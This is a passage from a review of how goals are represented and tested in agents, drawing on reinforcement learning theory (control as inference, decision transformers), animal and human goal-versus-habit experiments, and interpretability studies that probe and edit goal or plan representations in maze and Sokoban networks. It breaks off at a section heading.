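
Millidge and colleagues contrast active inference with methods that keep an unbiased model of the world and represent the goal separately. They say that the model in active inference is biased and tends to predict that the agent's preferences will be fulfilled. They cite considerable empirical support for active inference, but their own comparison is mathematical and does not settle which way of representing goals is better. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) notes that active inference makes the symmetry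 between beliefs and preferences part of what it is to be an agent, and that the theory has attracted sustained criticism.

### Goal-models

In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes thinking of an agent's goals as *goal-models*, which are the same type of thing as world-models except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. The idea comes from predictive processing, a group of theories closely related to active inference. One attraction is that this lets us talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, and about moving towards the goal, whereas a utility function does not by itself specify which way to move.

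Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function can score almost any possible world, but typically from a few simple features, such as how much people consume. An architect's vision of a great cathedral is far more detailed, down to how the parts fit together, but it may not help her score buildings that are nothing like it. Ngo thinks that asking her whether she would swap some chance of one cathedral for a different chance of another would be the wrong question. She keeps comparing the building with her ideal and changing it to bring it closer. Similarly, a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

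This works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A school student who wants to run a large company has to choose between plans according to how likely each is to succeed. These plans are gambles, and as the old boiler example showed, knowing which outcome is best does not settle which gamble to take. Ngo suggests that the standards for such choices come from another steering process, in which people keep their lives consistent with an idea of themselves, such as "I'm a good person". He adds that they sometimes do this by avoiding evidence that might prove the idea false. A goal is then influencing what they believe.

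Ngo calls goal-models a fairly inchoate idea and offers no experiments. One commenter thinks they could help an agent through an ontological crisis, because a goal-model's internal structure might show how to repair the goal when one of its parts turns out not to exist. The commenter gives no method for doing this.

### States that come from the goal

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent's goal determines which states it distinguishes. An *experience* is a sequence of actions and observations. Each policy gives a probability distribution over experiences, and a goal ranks these distributions. A *telic state* is a class of distributions that the goal ranks equally.

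For example, there may be six routes from your home to the park. If you only want to reach the park, all six belong to the same telic state. If you also want coffee, they split into routes that pass the café and routes that don't. The goal creates this distinction and makes the café routes better, so states and values arise together. The idea draws on the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who argued that we class different objects as cups because they all serve our purpose of drinking.

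This kind of agent always has a state for its goal to refer to, because the goal defines the states. But telic states alone are not enough for planning. If you remembered only that every route reached the park, you couldn't find the café when you later wanted coffee. Amir and colleagues therefore assume that the agent also has a fixed model of its environment, which predicts what it will observe after each action. The goal changes how the agent groups those predictions but not their probabilities. Amir and colleagues accept that the model may be imperfect, so the agent can still be wrong about where a route leads.

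Some findings from neuroscience fit this proposal. Amir and colleagues cite evidence that place cells in the hippocampus, which respond to an animal's location, favour the locations of goals. They also cite evidence that grid cells, which provide a kind of coordinate system, adapt to the animal's current goal. This shows that the brain's maps depend on goals, but a separate goal system that directed attention to useful places could have the same effect. The proposal also predicts that brain areas usually thought to encode either states or values encode both together. Amir and colleagues call their predictions about the brain speculative.

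### Planning by assuming success

Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes a different way to turn planning into inference. We add a variable O to the model, which is true if the agent behaves optimally, and make its probability depend on the reward r:

P(O | s, a) ∝ exp(r(s, a))

The agent then assumes that O is true and infers which actions it probably took. This lets programmers use the many existing inference algorithms for planning. If the environment involves no chance, the most probable course of action is the one with the highest total reward, as it should be.

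Chance can make the method favour the wrong action. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The safe action has the higher expected reward, 1 against 0.6. But the method gives the two actions these weights:

safe: exp(1) = 2.72

gamble: 0.2 × exp(3) + 0.8 × exp(0) = 4.02 + 0.80 = 4.82

If both actions were equally likely beforehand, it chooses the gamble with probability 4.82 / (2.72 + 4.82), or about 64%. It also becomes confident of winning:

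P(win | gamble, O) = 4.02 / 4.82 ≈ 0.83

These weights are greater than 1, so they can't be probabilities. Levine points out that we can fix this by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward, which scales all the weights equally and leaves both results unchanged.

The 83% would be correct if we had been told that a gambler behaved optimally, in the odd sense that makes high rewards a sign of optimality, and wanted to know whether she had won. But an agent that is still deciding does not have that information. Levine explains that the method treats the agent as if it could influence how the environment responds as well as its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the resulting optimism an artifact of exact inference.

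We could not detect the false prediction from the agent's choice alone, because a risk-seeking agent with utility exp(reward) would also choose the gamble while correctly believing that it had a 20% chance of winning. Relying on the 83% as a forecast would do harm, for example if someone spent the winnings in advance. The method's choice also depends on the units of reward. If we divide every reward by four, the weights become 1.28 for the safe action and 1.22 for the gamble, so the method favours the safe action instead.

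### Holding the environment fixed

Levine's repair is to let the assumption of success change the agent's policy but not its predictions of how the environment will respond. The probability of winning therefore stays at 0.2. The agent now maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which leads it to choose actions with probability

π(a) ∝ exp(E[r | a])

This is the formula that MacDermott and colleagues use to model imperfect agents, with β equal to 1. The weights are exp(1) = 2.72 for the safe action and exp(0.6) = 1.82 for the gamble, so the agent plays safe about 60% of the time. When it gambles, it does so because of the bonus and still expects to lose. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the bonus less important, and the agent plays safe 98% of the time.

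Levine finds the repair a little unsatisfying because it departs from simply calculating probabilities in the original model, though he shows that it corresponds to a standard method of approximate inference. The repair also restores part of the separation between goals and beliefs that the approach seemed to remove, since the goal can now change what the agent does but not what it expects each action to lead to.

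Fixing the dynamics leaves another objection to the method unanswered. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) argues that the exponential of the reward is not a valid way to calculate how likely an action is to be optimal. Agents that use it can therefore explore poorly, even in simple environments, when finding a reward takes a long series of steps.

### Policies that copy lucky winners

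An agent can make the same mistake without calculating exp(reward). A *decision transformer*, a design from 2021, learns from records of past behaviour to predict the next action, given the current situation and the total reward that followed, called the *return*. To make it act, we give it a high return as input and carry out the action it predicts. That action is what agents in the records usually did when they got a return that high.

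Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that this can fail badly when chance affects the results. Their simplest test had three actions. One always paid 1, and the other two were gambles that lost on average. The records came from an agent that chose at random. In the records with a return of exactly 1, two thirds of the actions were the sure one and one third were a gamble that had happened to pay 1. That gamble pays −2.5 on average, so copying these records earns

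(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

even though we asked for 1. More data does not help, because choosing the records with a return of 1 always leaves out the times when the gamble lost. Even with the best choice of requested return, the decision transformer averaged −0.02. A standard method that estimates the value of each action earned 1.

They also used a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The decision transformer won at most 57% of games, while the standard method won 70%, and it did no better with 5 million steps of data than with 250,000. A third test used Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes would not play in the rightmost column. Its results are hard to interpret because they report the decision transformer's best score as 0.8 in a table but write in the text that it could not exceed 0.2. Earlier tests had mostly used games and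 simulated robots with little randomness, which hid the problem.

Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, a policy of this kind reliably achieves a goal only if

P(next state | past states and actions, goal achieved) = P(next state | past states and actions)

so knowing that the agent succeeded must tell us nothing about its luck. Levine's repair imposes much the same condition. Their own remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups that reflect what the agent did but not how lucky it was, and replaces each return with the average for its group. In the simplest test, the records could be grouped by action, and only the sure action averages 1. ESPER earned 1 there and won 81% of games of 2048. But to separate behaviour from luck, it has to learn a reasonably good model of the environment.

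Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, is more favourable to copying success. He proves that copying the actions in successful records never does worse than the policy that produced those records, provided "success" means what we really want. But the improvement may be tiny. If a policy picks each of two actions half the time, and they succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, copying its successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%.

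Copying successful records can make performance worse if only very high returns count as successes. Suppose half our records show the safe action from the earlier example and half show the gamble, for an average reward of 0.8. If success means a return above 1, every successful record is a winning gamble, so a policy that copies them always gambles and its average reward falls to 0.6. Suppose we instead mark each record as a success with probability equal to its return divided by 3. The safe action then succeeds a third of the time and the gamble a fifth, and a policy that copies these successes plays safe 62.5% of the time and averages 0.85. In one of Russo's simulations, however, a moderately high threshold helped to pick out an action that reliably did well.

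In a game, a high return may also come from facing a weak opponent. One later version of the decision transformer is therefore given a good worst-case return as its target. But *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that this version calculates the worst case correctly only when the environment itself involves no chance.

### Does planning backwards make people optimistic?

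*Backchaining causes wishful thinking* tries to explain why people believe what they would like to be true. *Backchaining* means starting from a goal, finding an action that would achieve it, then finding something that would make that action possible, and so on back to the present. The essay argues that our minds treat believing something as just another action in the plan. A planner can include an action once it finds one way to meet the action's preconditions, without looking for everything that could prevent it.

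This is a good way to plan ordinary actions, because we usually find out quickly if they fail. If you put a rock in a fire, you can see whether it is there. Beliefs often get no such check. Someone planning a picnic for Saturday needs dry weather, so she looks for a forecast that predicts it and stops when she finds one. The mistakes also accumulate. If a plan depends on five independent beliefs, each with a 60% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 8%.

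The essay supports this with a story about how planning evolved, but reports no experiments. Planning backwards does not have to involve the one-sided search for evidence in the picnic example. Levine's calculations run backwards from the last step both before and after his repair, but only the unrepaired version is over-optimistic. A person who plans backwards could likewise ask what might go wrong at each step.

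*Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) tested how the direction in which people plan affects their predictions of when they will finish. In the first of its four experiments, 232 students imagined that it was 2 p.m. and they had to get ready for a dinner date at 8 p.m. Some filled in a timeline from the date back to the present, some worked forwards, and others were not told which direction to use. They all then predicted when they would be ready. In every experiment, the people who planned backwards predicted later times. The fourth also recorded when people finished a task, and the backward planners' predictions were less over-optimistic. The backward planners' answers to other questions suggested that planning this way may have drawn their attention to obstacles and interruptions.

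These results are evidence against the idea that planning backwards makes people too hopeful, at least when they write out a plan for an everyday task. They do not directly test the essay's mechanism, which is an automatic habit of mind. Writing a timeline makes people go through the steps one by one, which the automatic process may fail to do. Predicting when you will finish a task is also different from judging something you can't control, such as the weather.

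### Predicting first and choosing afterwards

A proposal from March 2026 recommends that people keep prediction separate from the pursuit of their goals. They should imagine what might happen as impartially as they can, decide only what to do now, and leave later decisions to their later selves, who will know more. The proposal warns against clinging to an outcome by refusing to imagine any future without it. People can easily avoid thinking about a bad future by treating it as improbable, but this leaves them unprepared if it happens. The proposal is based on informal observation of people, not a controlled test.

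Some research that Wiese and colleagues review supports the idea that predictions improve when people separate them from their desires. People may dismiss possible obstacles because they want to finish early, but they seem less likely to do this if they imagine the task from an outside observer's point of view. In another study, people who based their predictions on how long earlier tasks had taken showed no overall bias. Both methods may reduce the influence of what people want. But they also change which information people use, so we cannot be sure that separating prediction from desire caused the improvement.

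Goals and beliefs cannot be completely separated. A chess player doesn't have time to examine every sequence of moves, so her goal has to influence which ones she considers. But she makes a mistake if she judges a strong reply from her opponent unlikely because it would ruin her plan. She must also predict her own later moves, which depend on her goal. A commenter on Ngo's essay notes that decision transformers handle this badly, because they rely on implicit predictions about how later actions will be chosen. If players in the training games usually followed a strong opening with a blunder, a decision transformer conditioned on winning may avoid that opening, even if a better player could win with it.

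## Tests of goal-directed action in animals and people

We could check whether the heater agent was acting on its goal by swapping its utilities. An experimenter can't edit a rat's preferences that directly or read its predictions, but can change what the rat's actions lead to, or make it dislike the result, and see whether it acts differently.

### Belief and desire

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an action is goal-directed if it depends on a belief that the action causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these requirements the *belief criterion* and the *desire criterion*. Suppose a dog runs to the door whenever its owner picks up the lead. The dog may want a walk and believe that going to the door will get it one, or the sight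 of the lead may trigger the running without any such belief or desire. The behaviour would look the same to the owner in both cases.

Each criterion has its own test. To test for the belief, the experimenter breaks or reverses the link between the action and the outcome. To test for the desire, she keeps that link but reduces the outcome's value, for example by making the animal ill after it eats the food. The first test changes P(s | do(a)) in the expected utility formula and the second changes U(s), so an agent that chooses by that formula should respond to both changes once it has learned about them. Neither test would work on a Weather Watcher, because it has no behaviour to measure.

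Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend these strict standards by arguing that we too easily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. We are tempted to do so even when a sunflower turns towards the light. Observing animals in their natural surroundings doesn't help much, because evolution has fitted their behaviour to those surroundings, where it will look rational whatever produces it, so the experimenter has to put the animal somewhere the usual rules don't hold.

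### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind for free. They then paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, making some rats averse to the food they had worked for and others averse to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

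The free food controlled for the general effects of illness, which might make a rat sluggish or put it off everything connected with the experiment. Rats in both groups had been ill, but the groups differed in whether the food they now disliked was the one they had earned by pressing.

During the test the lever produced no food, an arrangement psychologists call *extinction*. If pressing had still produced pellets, even a rat with no idea what the lever did could have pressed, tasted something nasty and learned to press less. With no food in the test, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. It has never pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so a representation of the pellet has to connect the two lessons. All rats gradually stop pressing when no food arrives, so the evidence is the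 difference between the groups.

### Walking away from the food

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, changed what an action led to. He put forty hungry chicks, only a few days old, one at a time into a straight runway containing a food cup they had learned to eat from. Whenever a chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If such a chick starts at a distance d from the cup and walks a distance x towards it, the gap becomes

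d + 2x − x = d + x

so approaching the food drives it away. The chick can reach the cup only by walking a distance d in the opposite direction. For the other chicks the cup moved half as far as they did, and they had only to walk twice the usual distance.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial.

| | Only the cup moved | All the visible surroundings moved |
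|---|---|---|
| Chicks that had to walk away | 35% of trials successful | 22% of trials successful |
| Chicks that had to walk further | 99% | 94% |

On the last day Hershberger also ran trials with the motor switched off, and every group reached the food at least 96% of the time. The chicks that failed with the motor running were therefore hungry enough to seek the food and could walk well enough to reach it. They had kept chasing the cup, sometimes so fast that they slipped and fell.

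The chicks failed in much the same way as the thermostat whose wiring the electrician reversed, and Hershberger's explanation was similar. He thought a chick selects something to approach, and its legs then automatically do whatever normally makes that thing look larger. On this account, the chick has a target but no belief about how to reach it, so it had nothing to revise after ten days of failure. One chick found a way round the problem and succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall, stepped sideways until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was in front of it, and then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head in the wrong place, it chased the cup like the others.

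Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks might still have believed that approach brings food, since chasing the cup seemed to work about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied with a record of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small visual signal that came before food. They then arranged for each peck to cancel the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pigeon stopped pecking. The food then came back, so the signal predicted food again and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in forty trials.

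An occasional reward for pecking can't explain the pattern, because the pigeon resumed pecking after it had earned food by *not* pecking. The bird seems to have responded to how reliably food followed the signal, regardless of how its own pecks affected the food. This record comes from a single pigeon and was offered as an illustration, but some of Hershberger's chicks behaved similarly. When only the cup moved, the chicks could reach it by walking to a piece of tape on the wall that marked where they would meet it. They got better at this for several days, but then they began turning to the cup too early, which sent it away, and their success rate fell.

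Allen and Bekoff also argued that a belief or desire can cause behaviour that fails both tests. Davidson's climber is an example, since his wish and belief made his hands go slack but did not guide them. Heyes and Dickinson accept that this happens, but object that nobody has explained how to recognise it from behaviour, so an action that fails the tests gives no evidence of a belief or desire, even if one was present.

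### Learning what an outcome is worth

A change in hunger does not always change how much a rat works for food. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets, then fed them more and tested them with the lever no longer delivering pellets. Being less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed, unless they had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Balleine had found in 1992 that rats trained to press while well fed likewise did not press more when he made them hungry, unless they had previously eaten the food while hungry.

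The usual explanation is *incentive learning*. A rat learns how good a food is by eating it, and must do so separately in each state, such as hungry or full. Suppose a rat has learned while hungry to give the pellets a value of 1, and would enjoy them only a tenth as much after a large meal. If it has never eaten them when full, it still relies on the value of 1 and presses the lever as before. After eating a few when full, it learns a value of 0.1 for that state and presses less. Similarly, someone packing for her first sea voyage may bring her favourite rich food and discover only on board that she can't face it when seasick.

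Besides having a bodily need and knowing what the lever produces, the rat therefore has to attach a value to its representation of the pellets. A change in hunger does not alter that value by itself. The rat has to work out how an old reward applies to new states of its own body, much as De Blanc's agents had to work out how an old goal applied to new states of the world.

Dickinson and Dawson showed in the late 1980s that hungry rats change how hard they work for sugar solution when they become thirsty, provided they have had the chance to consume both sugar solution and dry pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson imagine a researcher who doesn't know this. She makes hungry rats thirsty and expects them to change how hard they work for the solution. If they don't, she might wrongly conclude that they were never acting for the sake of it. So when behaviour fails to change, either it was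 not goal-directed or the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

### Rats that keep pressing

Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that practice can make rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer like. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after he made them averse to the pellets, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked them. Psychologists call behaviour that persists in this way a *habit*. On the standard theory, repeated reward strengthens a direct connection between a stimulus, such as the sight of the lever, and the response of pressing, until the stimulus triggers the response without any thought of the pellet. The rat still dislikes the food, but the missing link is selection, because the dislike no longer affects whether the rat presses the lever.

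The evidence from rats is mixed. López, Soto and Bura (2016) contrast Adams's result with a conflicting one by Colwill and Triola (2002). The reward schedule also matters. If every tenth press earns a pellet, a rat that presses faster eats more. If a pellet becomes available every minute or so and the next press collects it, pressing faster earns almost no extra food. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), animals trained on the second kind of schedule are less sensitive to the spoiling of their reward. This makes sense if such schedules give them less experience of the food depending on what they do.

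### Trying to give people habits

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people behave like Adams's rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits by extra training. The first three experiments used their own tasks, and the last two repeated Tricomi's experiment, with salty popcorn replacing corn chips in Amsterdam.

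| Participants | Outcome, and how the experimenters changed its value | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | Shocks to the wrist, disconnected on one side | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | Loud noises, with one earpiece removed | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | Coins, some of which now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| 64 (New York) | Snacks, eaten until unwanted | One day or three |
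| 51 (Amsterdam) | Snacks, eaten until unwanted | One day or three |

More training did not produce stronger habits in any of these experiments. In the first, participants pressed a foot pedal to cancel each shock. After the experimenters disconnected one wrist from the shocks, participants responded 74% less to the signal for that side and only 2% less to the other. The New York participants who trained for three days pressed their keys about 8,600 times on average, compared with 1,900 for those who trained for one day, but they cut back on the unwanted snack just as well.

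Some of these tests were easy to pass. In the shock experiment, the signals appeared on the left or right of the screen, so participants could have ignored the side that no longer mattered. The noise experiment prevented this by showing every signal in the centre. In the noise experiment, the effect of training was nearly statistically significant, but it did not fit the pattern expected of a habit, because the people with the most practice were at least as flexible as those with half as much.

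Perhaps spoiling the outcome is the wrong test for people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the belief test instead. They measured how far an outcome depends on an action by

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

During training, participants earned coins with probability 0.6 in any second in which they pressed a key and never earned any otherwise, so ΔP was 0.6. During the test, pressing still paid with probability 0.6, but waiting paid with probability 0.9. ΔP was then −0.3, so the best policy was not to press the key.

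In the first of three experiments, fifty students practised with one signal for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for 6. By the end, they pressed in about 90% of the seconds available. When the rule changed, this fell to 38% for the signal with more practice and 36% for the other. The data were about seven times more likely if extra practice made no difference than if it strengthened the habit. The other two experiments showed no effect either.

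This test can't be run in extinction, because participants have to see coins arrive without a press to discover that the rule has changed. Someone who stopped pressing might have revised a belief about the key, or the free coins might have gradually trained her to wait, so a habit could fade during the test itself. The two tests also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which damage around the hippocampus left rats unable to adjust to a change in what their actions caused, although they still adjusted when the outcome lost its value.

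### A habit, or a reward they still wanted?

Two other teams, led by Pool and Gera, repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found that three days of training had no more effect than one. But when they sorted participants by behaviour, they found that most people in both training groups had failed to cut back on the snack they had just eaten their fill of. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that one day is enough.

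Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that many of these people still wanted the snack. The participants knew nobody would make them eat what they won, and they could have been saving it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, because they were embarrassed or wanted to go home, and others may have pressed the key because it was less dull than doing nothing. All of these people would still be pursuing goals, though not the ones the experimenters had in mind. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also point out that if one day of practice creates a habit, three days should create a stronger one.

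They repeated the task with 107 students and replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds, each worth money. After training, participants received a message that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Extra training again made no difference, but most participants stopped pressing for the outcome that now reduced their earnings. Participants had rated how pleasant each outcome was before the test, and the ratings of those who kept pressing tended to suggest that they had missed or misunderstood the message. In a new analysis of Pool's and Gera's data, participants who kept pressing similarly tended to be those who still liked the snack.

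A correlation of this kind doesn't rule out that some people in the earlier experiments had a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also expected the students to form a single goal-directed group, but their analysis found two. Still, their explanation, unlike the idea of instant habits, accounts for why so many more people adjusted when the change in value was clearer.

People do show habits when they have no time to think. In another type of experiment, described by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, participants had to respond at a moment set by the experimenter. When that moment came very soon after the signal, they often gave an old, practised response that was no longer correct. The same people responded correctly when they had longer to prepare, so practice had evidently given them a habit that they could override with enough time.

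A person can therefore have both a habit and a goal, and a test of behaviour shows only which one controlled the response. If a rat or a person adjusts in extinction to a change in an outcome's value, that is good evidence that the value was guiding the action. A failure to adjust is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a strong habit, weak control by the goal, or an outcome that never lost its value. De Wit and colleagues apply this to people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often keep responding after an outcome has lost its value. Psychologists had usually attributed this to overactive habits, but if these tests don't detect the effects of practice even in healthy people, trouble acting on goals becomes a more likely explanation.

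### Knowing a rule and not following it

Molinero and colleagues cite a study by Vaghi and colleagues of people with the same disorder. The patients could correctly report how much their actions affected the outcome, but this knowledge did not control their behaviour, and they kept responding more than healthy people did when the effect was weak.

John Duncan and colleagues described an especially clear form of this in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe* (1996) and called it *goal neglect*. Participants watched two streams of letters and numbers, side by side on a screen, and read out only the letters on one side. Towards the end of each trial, a sign appeared between the streams. A plus meant they should read from the right for the rest of the trial, and a minus meant the left. Some participants kept reading from the side they were already on, trial after trial. When asked afterwards what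 the signs meant, they explained the rule correctly.

Neglect was most common among people with frontal lobe damage and among healthy people who scored low on reasoning tests. It was also more likely when the task was new, when nothing drew attention to mistakes, and when participants had several requirements to keep in mind.

Following the rule was not a mere wish for these participants, since switching sides was easy and they knew how to do it. They also hadn't practised the task enough to have a strong habit. Explaining a rule when asked may be much easier than remembering it unprompted at the right moment, as the letters go past. For those few seconds the rule was a stated objective but not an operative goal, even though the participants had stated it sincerely and remembered it accurately.

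### Reasons for choices that people did not make

People can also state a goal that had no part in their choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in 2005. They held up two photographs of women's faces, asked the participant which was more attractive, and handed over the chosen photograph for the participant to explain the choice. On a few trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead.

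The 120 participants detected only about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

The earrings can't have been the reason for this man's choice. The implications for ordinary explanations are less clear. People described their reasons with similar confidence and detail whether or not the photograph had been swapped, which suggests that they may often work out a plausible reason afterwards. But a true explanation and an invented one could sound alike, so the similarity doesn't show that the explanations of unswapped choices were false. The choice was also trivial, and many participants may have had only a slight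 preference to explain.

An invented reason can still affect later choices. In a 2014 study, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between the same pairs of faces a second time. Those who had accepted a swap were more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. Believing that they had preferred it seems to have made them prefer it, so a preference they only stated in the first round could have guided their choice in the second.

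The man who liked earrings might therefore look for them in future, even though they played no part in his first choice. Asking him again wouldn't show whether he does, because he would presumably give the same answer either way. To find out, an experimenter would have to show him the same faces with and without earrings and see whether his choices changed.

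## Goal representations inside trained planners

Researchers can test a neural network more directly than an animal or a person, because they can inspect and change its internal workings. But a trained network contains no labelled utility function. It turns an input into an action through layers of numbers called *activations*, and researchers must work out which of these represent a goal and whether they affect the network's behaviour.

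### Reading a goal and changing it

Researchers usually look for information in a network with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

Suppose a network controls a heater, and we tell it whether we want the room warm or cold. Two of its activations, a and b, are both 1 when we ask for warmth and −1 when we ask for cold. The network switches the heater on whenever a is positive, and nothing depends on b. A probe can read our request perfectly from either activation. But if we ask for warmth, setting a to −1 turns the heater off, while setting only b to −1 leaves it on.

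A probe that can see both activations may learn to use their average, (a + b)/2. Researchers often intervene on a network by shifting its activations in the direction a probe has learned. With this probe, half of any shift would go into b and have no effect, so a shift that would be large enough if applied to a alone might fail. We could then wrongly conclude that the goal we tried to set has no effect on the network's behaviour.

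An intervention can also produce the behaviour we predicted but mislead us about how the network normally produces it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods produce activations unlike those that normally occur, and that these can activate pathways that are normally inactive. For example, setting b to 50 might switch the heater on by a route that never operates while b stays between −1 and 1. Copying in activations recorded from another real input reduces this risk.

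A network may also represent another agent's goal. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a network that predicts where simulated agents are heading. The network's developers edited its representation of an agent's mental state and compared the new prediction with what a simulated agent in that altered state would do. The two were consistent under controlled conditions. The edited representation affects the network's output, but that output is a forecast, so the experiment doesn't show that the network has a goal of its own.

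### A maze and a piece of cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal in a 3.5-million-parameter network that navigates mazes to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

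In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner fork, the network reached the cheese 71% of the time. A statistical model using three distances correctly predicted whether it would do so in 82% of cases. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which seemed to matter even after controlling for the number of steps, although the walls make it irrelevant to how long the journey takes.

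About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By inspecting them, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels whose activations were high where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, though they seem to carry some other information too.

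Changing a single activation could also redirect the network. Mini and colleagues raised one activation out of 32,768 to 5.5, at the point in channel 55 corresponding to a square they had chosen. The network often went towards that square instead of the real cheese. The edit did not always work, just as the network did not always go towards real cheese.

To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path. In mazes 13 squares across, this averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These probabilities are per move, so even at 0.695 the chance of making ten correct moves in a row is under 3%, although a network that takes a wrong turn may still recover. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the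 top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of responding to cheese.

Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, but the edits may have changed the network's information about the maze rather than its goal. Someone persuaded that her keys are in the kitchen will look there, though her goal of finding them is unchanged. In another experiment, they recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted this difference while the network was running. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese, and often behaved exactly as if there were none. Adding the difference did not make it seek cheese more. Both results make sense if the edit affects whether the network detects cheese.

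In a clearer change of goal, the network would still represent the cheese's location correctly but head somewhere else. Mini and colleagues came closer to this with an edit derived from mazes they had altered to open a path to the extreme top right. Adding the edit made the network more likely to head for that corner. They suspect that it raises the corner's priority, but it may instead make the network represent a path there as open.

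### Plans in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one pushed into a corner is stuck, and a good player has to think several moves ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays the game well although nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network processes each position several times before it moves.

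Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. The probes used only the activations at that square, yet they predicted far better than probes given the board itself. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Making the network wait five steps before moving made the predictions more accurate.

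To test whether the network was using these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network takes the short route without any edits. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for the first step of the long route to the activations for the square where that step applies. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

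| What the edit changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied widely in their effects, and some evidently pushed the player off the short route too. But the edits based on the probes worked much better, and after them the network's arrows often traced the long route. Bush and colleagues had marked only the first step of that route, so the network computed the rest.

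This is good evidence that the decoded plan affects the network's moves. But the edits changed only how the network pursued its goal, since it still put every box on a target. They don't show where that goal is represented or whether it could be replaced.

### A preference with no number to edit

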